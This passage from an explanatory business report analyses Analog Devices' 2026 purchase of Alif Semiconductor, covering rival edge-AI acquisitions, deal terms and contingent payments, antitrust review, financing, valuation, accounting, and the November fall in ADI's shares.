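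ST has been competing for these customers since October 2023, when it began supplying the STM32N6 to selected companies. It has published promotional endorsements from six of them, including LG, Lenovo and the industrial sensor maker Carlo Gavazzi. ADI has not named any of Alif's customers.

Because Alif and Renesas both use Arm's Ethos-U55, a Renesas customer with a network compiled for that processor could move to Alif with less effort than an ST customer could. An Alif customer could switch to Renesas just as easily if its network did not need the U85 or Alif's extra memory.

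### What other buyers paid for

NXP, Qualcomm and TI have also bought, or agreed to buy, companies in edge AI and small connected devices. Each was missing something different.

NXP agreed in February 2025 to pay $307 million in cash for Kinara, an American company that makes separate NPU chips, and completed the purchase that October. Kinara's second-generation chip, the Ara-2, is rated at up to 40 trillion operations per second, nearly 200 times the rating of Alif's U85. It works beside a larger processor in products such as industrial computers and needs far more power than a coin cell can supply. NXP also gained Kinara's software, but it already had its own microcontrollers, a small NPU and a large sales force. ADI paid more than four times as much up front for Alif and gained a whole range of microcontrollers.

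Qualcomm, best known for its phone chips, made two deals in 2025 for software and access to developers. In March it announced the purchase of Edge Impulse, whose tools help engineers collect data, train small neural networks and load them onto chips from many makers. That purchase had closed by October, when Qualcomm agreed to buy Arduino, an Italian maker of simple circuit boards and programming tools that hobbyists, students and engineers use to build prototypes. Qualcomm did not disclose either price, and the Arduino deal still needed regulators' approval when it was announced.

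Arduino says it has more than 33 million users. Few of them will ever buy chips in large volumes, but some will design products at work and choose parts they already know. ADI did not get a comparable user base from Alif. It has CodeFusion Studio and now Alif's development kits, but it will have to persuade developers to use them.

TI's purchase is by far the largest. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $7.5 billion in cash for Silicon Labs, and the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. TI would gain Silicon Labs' customers and about 1,200 products, many of them wireless microcontrollers for smart homes, meters and medical devices. It also plans to make the chips in its own factories, and expects this to provide part of $450 million in annual savings.

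Of these companies, Silicon Labs sells the products most similar to Alif's, and some of its wireless chips already contain a small AI accelerator. If TI's purchase of Silicon Labs goes through, TI will be able to offer both radios and NPUs, in direct competition with Alif's Balletto. But Silicon Labs is much more established than Alif, with revenue of about $785 million in 2025. TI agreed to pay between nine and ten times that amount.

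ADI made another large purchase in 2026, Empower Semiconductor, also to fill a gap in its products. Evertiq's *Analog Devices completes acquisition of Empower Semiconductor* (2026) reported the deal complete in July and gave the price as $1.5 billion in cash. Empower's chips deliver power to the large processors in the data centers that run AI today. ADI paid slightly more up front for Empower than for Alif, whose market is still developing.

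## The terms, the price and how the deal closed

Analog Devices paid $1.35 billion in cash for Alif up front and may pay up to $200 million more, depending on what happens after the closing. The total could reach $1.55 billion. The boards of both companies approved these terms before Analog Devices announced them in September.

The up-front sum of $1.35 billion was "subject to the terms of the definitive agreement". Such agreements usually adjust the price for the acquired company's cash, debts and unpaid bills on the closing day, so ADI may have paid slightly more or less.

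Alif's owners took only cash and no ADI shares, so the value of their payment was unaffected when ADI's shares soon fell, dropping 17 percent on 24 November. Shares worth $1.35 billion the day before would have been worth about $1.12 billion after the fall.

### The $200 million that ADI may pay later

Contingent consideration is the part of a purchase price that the buyer pays only if agreed conditions are later met. It can help a buyer and seller settle on a price when they disagree about the company's future.

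Suppose Alif's owners saw an 80 percent chance that the company would reach a sales target, while ADI put the chance at 40 percent. A $200 million payment tied to the target would be worth $160 million to the owners on average, but ADI would expect it to cost $80 million. If the owners accepted $120 million less up front in return, each side would consider itself $40 million better off.

The arrangement also moves some of the risk from ADI to the sellers, compared with paying everything at closing. If Alif misses its targets, ADI keeps the $200 million.

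ADI now controls much of what determines whether Alif succeeds. It sets the budget for new chips and tells its sales force what to promote. It could also sell an Alif chip cheaply in a bundle with its own data converters, which would make Alif's sales look smaller. Sellers therefore often ask the buyer to promise a minimum investment or agree on how to count bundled sales.

Such payments can depend on sales, on finishing a new chip by a certain date, or on key engineers staying for several years. If people lose a payment by leaving their jobs, accountants generally treat it as wages, not as part of the purchase price.

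ADI has not said which conditions apply to Alif, and it probably did not publish the agreement with its announcement. According to secwatch.observer's *Analog Devices to acquire Alif Semiconductor for $1.35B in cash* (2026), an automated summary of the regulatory filing, ADI filed the news under the headings for general disclosures and exhibits, not the one American companies use for major agreements outside their ordinary business. ADI may have considered the purchase too small to count as major, since the up-front price was less than 3 percent of its total assets.

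ADI's later accounts may indicate how likely it thought it was to pay the contingent $200 million. When a deal closes, the buyer has to estimate the value of any contingent payment, record it as a liability, and update the estimate until the payment is made or is no longer due. For example, if the $200 million depended on a single target and ADI recorded a liability of $80 million, readers could infer that ADI saw roughly a 40 percent chance of paying.

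### Antitrust review and closing

The purchase also had to go through US antitrust review. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a deal this large must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days. The law exists because stopping a merger is much easier than separating two companies that have already combined their staff, products and customers.

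If neither agency objects or asks for more, the companies can close the deal when the period ends. An agency that sees a possible problem can send a "second request" for documents and data. The waiting period then runs until 30 days after the companies supply them, which often takes many months.

Antitrust agencies had little reason to worry about this deal. ADI and Alif both sold microcontrollers with NPUs, but so did five much larger rivals. The agencies might also have asked whether ADI would make its sensors and converters work badly with other companies' processors, but doing so would have reduced ADI's analog sales.

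Analog Devices had expected to close the purchase before the end of 2026 and completed it in November, less than ten weeks after the announcement. That was enough time to prepare the antitrust notification and wait 30 days, but hardly enough to answer a second request, so the review almost certainly ended without an in-depth investigation.

The deal closed in November, after ADI's fiscal 2026 ended on 31 October. ADI's record results for that year therefore include none of Alif's sales or costs, which will first appear in fiscal 2027.

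### How ADI could pay

The up-front price equals about 9 percent of ADI's fiscal 2026 revenue and a quarter of that year's free cash flow, which was $5.45 billion. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment.

In LSEG's *Q2 2026 Analog Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript from May, chief financial officer Puccio repeated ADI's policy of returning 100 percent of free cash flow to shareholders over the long term. Dividends take 40 to 60 percent, and the rest goes to share buybacks. ADI returned $5.4 billion in fiscal 2026, nearly all of its free cash flow. That left almost nothing for acquisitions, so ADI had to pay for Alif from its savings or with borrowed money.

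Analog Devices (ADI) had fairly little cash when it agreed to the deal. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to 1 August, lists $2.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, of which only about $1 billion was in the United States. ADI could have paid for Alif from the total, but it also had to repay $900 million of notes in December, and the two payments would have used nearly all of the $2.3 billion.

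However, ADI could borrow easily. It had $9.2 billion of debt in August, a moderate amount for a company of its size, and could borrow up to $6 billion more from two bank credit lines. It had arranged one of them, a 364-day line of up to $3 billion, at the start of July. It could also sell investors up to $3 billion of commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, and had used only $1 billion of that limit.

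ADI's cash and short-term investments had risen to $5.2 billion by the end of October, according to *Analog Devices Just Plunged After Earnings. Is Its Dividend Now a Bargain?* (Lange, 2026). ADI's operations can explain only part of the increase. The table shows Lange's full-year figures minus the nine-month figures in the quarterly report.

| August to October 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments on 1 August | 2.3 |
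| Free cash flow | +2.0 |
| Dividends and share buybacks | −1.4 |
| Other sources, probably mostly new debt | +2.3 |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end of October | 5.2 |

The $2.3 billion from other sources is close to the $2.25 billion that ADI needed for Alif and the December notes, so ADI may well have borrowed the money for both in advance.

ADI's net leverage supports this explanation. Net leverage is debt minus cash, divided by annual profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. ADI's profit on that measure was roughly $7.8 billion in fiscal 2026. With $9.2 billion of debt and $5.2 billion of cash, the ratio would have been about 0.5. Lange gives it as 0.8, which implies debt of around $11.5 billion, about $2.3 billion more than in August.

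ADI could easily afford the interest even if it borrowed the full $1.35 billion price of Alif. It was paying an average of about 3.9 percent on its existing debt. At that rate, the interest would be $52 million a year, less than 1 percent of ADI's operating income. New debt may carry a somewhat higher rate, but not enough to threaten ADI's finances.

### The Empower purchase

Alif was ADI's second billion-dollar purchase of 2026, after the power-chip maker Empower. ADI agreed to buy Empower in May and closed the deal on 7 July for about $1.5 billion. Together the two purchases cost $2.85 billion up front, more than half of ADI's free cash flow in a record year.

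As AI processors use more power, the wiring that supplies them wastes more power as heat. Empower helps with this problem. Power is voltage multiplied by current, and these processors run at less than one volt, so one that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts needs 1,250 amps. The waste rises with the square of the current. With a resistance of only a ten-thousandth of an ohm, the wiring would waste 1,250² × 0.0001 ≈ 156 watts.

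At 48 volts, the same 1,000 watts would need only 21 amps, and the same wiring would waste less than a twentieth of a watt. Designers therefore try to keep the voltage high until the power is as close to the processor as possible. Empower's voltage regulators are small enough to make this easier. They can deliver power vertically, from directly below the processor, instead of across the circuit board from one side.

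Roche told investors in May that, by ADI's own figures, Empower's technology could make the power circuits up to four times smaller and cut the power used for data center computing by an estimated 10 to 15 percent. He also said it responds very quickly when an AI processor's demand for power jumps. He called Empower "the final piece" of a product range that manages power from the electrical grid to the processor core.

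ADI bought Empower for the fast-growing data center market, where LSEG reports that ADI's sales had risen by more than 90 percent in a year. Empower's chips also go to customers who already buy ADI's power chips, often for the same circuit board. Alif took ADI further from its main business, into programmable chips that need years of software support. But Empower was not a large business. ADI described the revenue and earnings Empower added in the first few weeks as immaterial, so in both deals ADI was paying mainly for future sales.

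### Whether the price was high

The first step in judging a young company's price is usually to divide it by annual revenue, but neither ADI nor Alif has published Alif's revenue. ADI will probably never have to, because US rules generally require a buyer to publish an acquired company's accounts only if the deal exceeds 20 percent on certain tests of size. One test compares the price with the buyer's market value. ADI was worth $183.5 billion just before its November results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ADI's fiscal 2026 growth was mostly driven by non-AI markets, CEO says* (2026), so Alif's price was about 0.7 percent of that.

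One can still work backward from different multiples to what Alif's revenue would be at each. The table below is an illustration, not an estimate, and assumes an average price of $5 per chip.

The last column shows how fast Alif would have to grow. If ADI wants its $1.35 billion to earn 10 percent a year, Alif would have to be worth $1.35 billion × 1.1⁵ = $2.17 billion after five years. If similar chip companies then sold for ten times revenue, Alif would need annual revenue of $217 million.

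| Price divided by revenue | Alif's annual revenue | Chips sold a year | Yearly growth needed to reach $217 million in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $270 million | 54 million | None |
| 10 | $135 million | 27 million | 10% |
| 20 | $68 million | 14 million | 26% |
| 50 | $27 million | 5 million | 52% |

A price of 10 times revenue would be fairly ordinary for a chip company in 2026. TI agreed to pay between nine and ten times revenue for Silicon Labs, and ADI's shares were worth about 12 times its revenue before they fell in November and 10 times afterward. At 50 times revenue, Alif would have to grow by 52 percent a year for five years. ADI's revenue grew by 38 percent in fiscal 2026, a year of record demand for its chips.

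Alif's revenue was probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top. Its second-generation chips had been on the market for only about a year, and many customers take longer than that to develop and launch a product. ADI's announcement of the deal also mentioned only production shipments and design wins, although a large revenue figure would have made the price look more reasonable. The omission is weak evidence, since buyers of private companies often don't disclose revenue.

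Another way to judge the price is to compare the deal with a share buyback. At the share price just before the November results, $1.35 billion would have bought back about 3.6 million ADI shares, or 0.7 percent of the total, giving each remaining shareholder a slightly larger share of ADI's profit. To benefit them as much, Alif would have to add about $47 million a year to ADI's profit after tax, based on ADI's adjusted earnings for fiscal 2026. It would have to add more in later years if ADI's other profits grew.

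Alif's own chips would not have to earn all of that. ADI keeps about 67 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to make its products. If Alif's chips only covered their own costs but helped ADI sell another $80 million of sensors, converters and power chips each year, ADI would earn about $47 million more after tax. Those extra sales would equal roughly half of 1 percent of ADI's revenue. ADI would actually need more than $80 million, because the calculation assumes it could make the sales without adding salespeople or engineers. Still, it shows how a buyer with a large sales force can justify a price that would look excessive to others.

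ADI could have designed similar chips itself, but that would have taken longer. It spent $533 million on research and development in the quarter to 1 August, so the price of Alif equals less than eight months of spending at that rate. Alif had developed two generations of chips for far less than ADI paid for the company. ADI therefore paid partly to avoid the wait and the risk that its own project would fail.

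Competition among buyers may have raised the price too. Alif hired Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that specializes in selling technology companies, and ADI hired the bank PJT Partners. A seller's bank often approaches several buyers, but neither company mentioned any other bidder when they announced the deal.

ADI could afford Alif, but the price is hard to justify unless Alif's sales grow quickly or lead to many sales of ADI's other products. The price was ordinary if Alif's revenue was already above $100 million, but high if it was $20 million or $30 million.

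### What Alif's investors earned

Published totals for the money Alif raised before the sale range from just over $70 million to $235 million. The lower figure may be an early total or leave out some funding rounds.

Given what Alif built, $235 million is a more plausible funding total than $70 million. A team of 150 people costing $200,000 each would need $30 million a year, or $210 million over the seven years from Alif's founding to its sale. At that rate, $70 million would have paid the team for less than two and a half years. Alif also had to pay for software licenses, Arm's designs and test chips, though sales would have covered some of its costs in the later years. Only a dated list of funding rounds could settle which total is correct.

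ADI's up-front payment was almost six times the higher funding total of $235 million, but the investors had to share it with the founders and any employees who owned stock. If outside investors owned 60 percent of Alif, they received $810 million, which is about 3.4 times the higher funding total and more than 11 times the lower one.

Averages like these can hide big differences between early and late investors. Suppose one investor paid $5 million for 20 percent of a new company, and later share sales reduced that stake to 10 percent. In a $1.35 billion sale, that investor would receive $135 million, or 27 times its money. An investor that paid $50 million for 10 percent shortly before the sale would also receive $135 million, but only 2.7 times its money.

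Kleiner Perkins was an early investor, so it probably earned a very good return. The amount depends on how much it invested in each round and what share it still owned at the time of the sale, and those figures are private. The investors may also receive part of the $200 million if Alif meets ADI's conditions.

### How ADI will record the purchase

After a purchase, the buyer has to divide the price among the things it can identify, such as cash, equipment, patents, chip designs and customer relationships. The rest of the price is called goodwill, which includes the skills of the staff, products that do not exist yet, and the benefits the buyer expects from combining the companies.

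ADI has already provisionally allocated the price it paid for Empower. It recorded $1.0 billion as goodwill and $0.6 billion as intangible assets, mostly technology, and subtracted $0.1 billion for future taxes. About two-thirds of the price was therefore goodwill, which covers things that ADI could not identify separately.

If ADI divided Alif's price in the same proportions, it would record about $0.9 billion of goodwill and $0.5 billion of intangible assets. The share for intangible assets could be larger, because Alif had a family of chips in production and customers who had designed products around them. Alif should first appear in ADI's regular accounts for the quarter ending around the end of January 2027. ADI has up to a year from the closing to correct the figures.

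How ADI divides the purchase price among the assets it acquired affects its reported profit. A company reduces the recorded value of acquired technology each year and counts the reduction, called amortization, as an expense. If ADI recorded $540 million of technology and spread it over ten years, its reported profit before tax would be $54 million a year lower. ADI leaves this expense out of the "adjusted" earnings that investors usually watch.

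ADI's forecast for the first quarter of fiscal 2027 may already include some of these costs. Faisal reports that ADI earned $3.40 a share in the fourth quarter, or $4.06 adjusted, a gap of 66 cents. For the following quarter, ADI forecasts $3.02 a share, or $3.82 adjusted, a gap of 80 cents. The extra 14 cents a share comes to nearly $70 million. Amortization of Alif's technology and the fees for the deal could account for part of the increase, as could other special costs. For comparison, the fees and related costs of buying Empower were $23.4 million.

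ADI checks goodwill regularly rather than reducing it on a fixed schedule, and writes it down if the business it belongs to is worth less than the accounts show. ADI already had $28 billion of goodwill in August, most of it from much larger purchases. Companies usually check goodwill for a whole division at once, so there may never be a visible write-down if Alif disappoints ADI but the rest of its division does well.

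### The fall in ADI's shares

ADI published its record fourth-quarter results on 24 November, soon after the Alif deal closed. Its shares fell 17.4 percent that day, from $378.75 to $312.95. Only a little of this was due to the wider market, as the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 1.5 percent, according to the Slovak financial site SmartArena's *Analog Devices* (2026). The shares recovered slightly to $318.23 the next day.

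The results were better than analysts had predicted, so Lange attributes the fall to ADI's outlook, which was for flat revenue but lower profit in the next quarter.

| | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 | ADI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted earnings per share | $4.06 | $3.82, give or take $0.20, for the next quarter |
| Adjusted operating margin | 52.3% | About 50.5% for the next quarter |
| Consumer revenue | $0.43 billion | Down 10 to 15% in the next quarter |
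| Automotive revenue | $1.04 billion | Down by a low single-digit percentage in the next quarter |
| Capital spending | $0.7 billion for the full year | $1.6 to $1.9 billion for fiscal 2027 |

The midpoint of ADI's planned capital spending, which pays for buildings and equipment, is $1.05 billion higher than in fiscal 2026. That one-year increase is more than three-quarters of what ADI paid up front for Alif. If cash from operations stayed the same, free cash flow would drop from $5.45 billion to about $4.4 billion, leaving less for dividends and buybacks. ADI's long-term plan was to spend 4 to 6 percent of revenue on capital projects, but the new plan would take 9 to 11 percent at the revenue ADI forecasts for the next quarter.

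Investors may also have worried that demand had risen too far. ADI's management said that sales in aerospace and defense, test equipment and data centers, which together made up about 30 percent of revenue, were above their long-term trend. These sales could fall if customers have bought ahead of their needs.

Roche partly answered this concern by saying that more than two-thirds of ADI's growth in fiscal 2026 came from markets not centered on AI. But those markets presumably include aerospace and defense, one of the three businesses running above trend. A slowdown there would hurt ADI even if AI spending continued.

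In August 2026, ADI did not have a growing surplus of chips it could not sell, another common worry when a chipmaker's growth slows. Its inventory had risen 17 percent since November 2025, to $1.93 billion, but its sales were growing faster. The inventory was enough for 131 days, compared with 130 days in November.

SmartArena cautions that the evidence does not prove any single cause for the fall. Investors do not have to explain why they sell, and the reasons usually come from commentators afterward.

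The Alif deal was too small to explain the fall in ADI's shares on 24 November. The shares fell by $65.80 each, reducing ADI's market value by about $32 billion. The up-front price of Alif was $1.35 billion, or $2.79 per ADI share. Even if investors had decided that day that Alif was worthless, that would have explained only about 4 percent of the drop. They also learned nothing new about the price that day, because ADI had published it in September.

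Alif's running costs cannot explain much of the weaker forecast either. A drop in the operating margin from 52.3 to 50.5 percent, on revenue of $4.4 billion, means about $79 million less profit for the quarter. To cause all of this, Alif would have to lose that much every quarter, or $316 million a year, which is more than the highest published total for the money it raised in seven years.

A smaller effect is quite possible. A loss of $15 million a quarter at Alif would lower ADI's margin by about a third of a percentage point, or roughly a fifth of the expected drop. Lange does not mention Alif among the causes of the lower margin, and the forecast figures do not separate Alif's costs from ADI's other spending.

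ADI's share price on 9 September, when investors first learned of the purchase, would be a fairer test of what they thought of it. Even that test would be weak, because Alif's price was about 0.7 percent of ADI's market value, and a large chipmaker's shares often move by more than that on a day without news.
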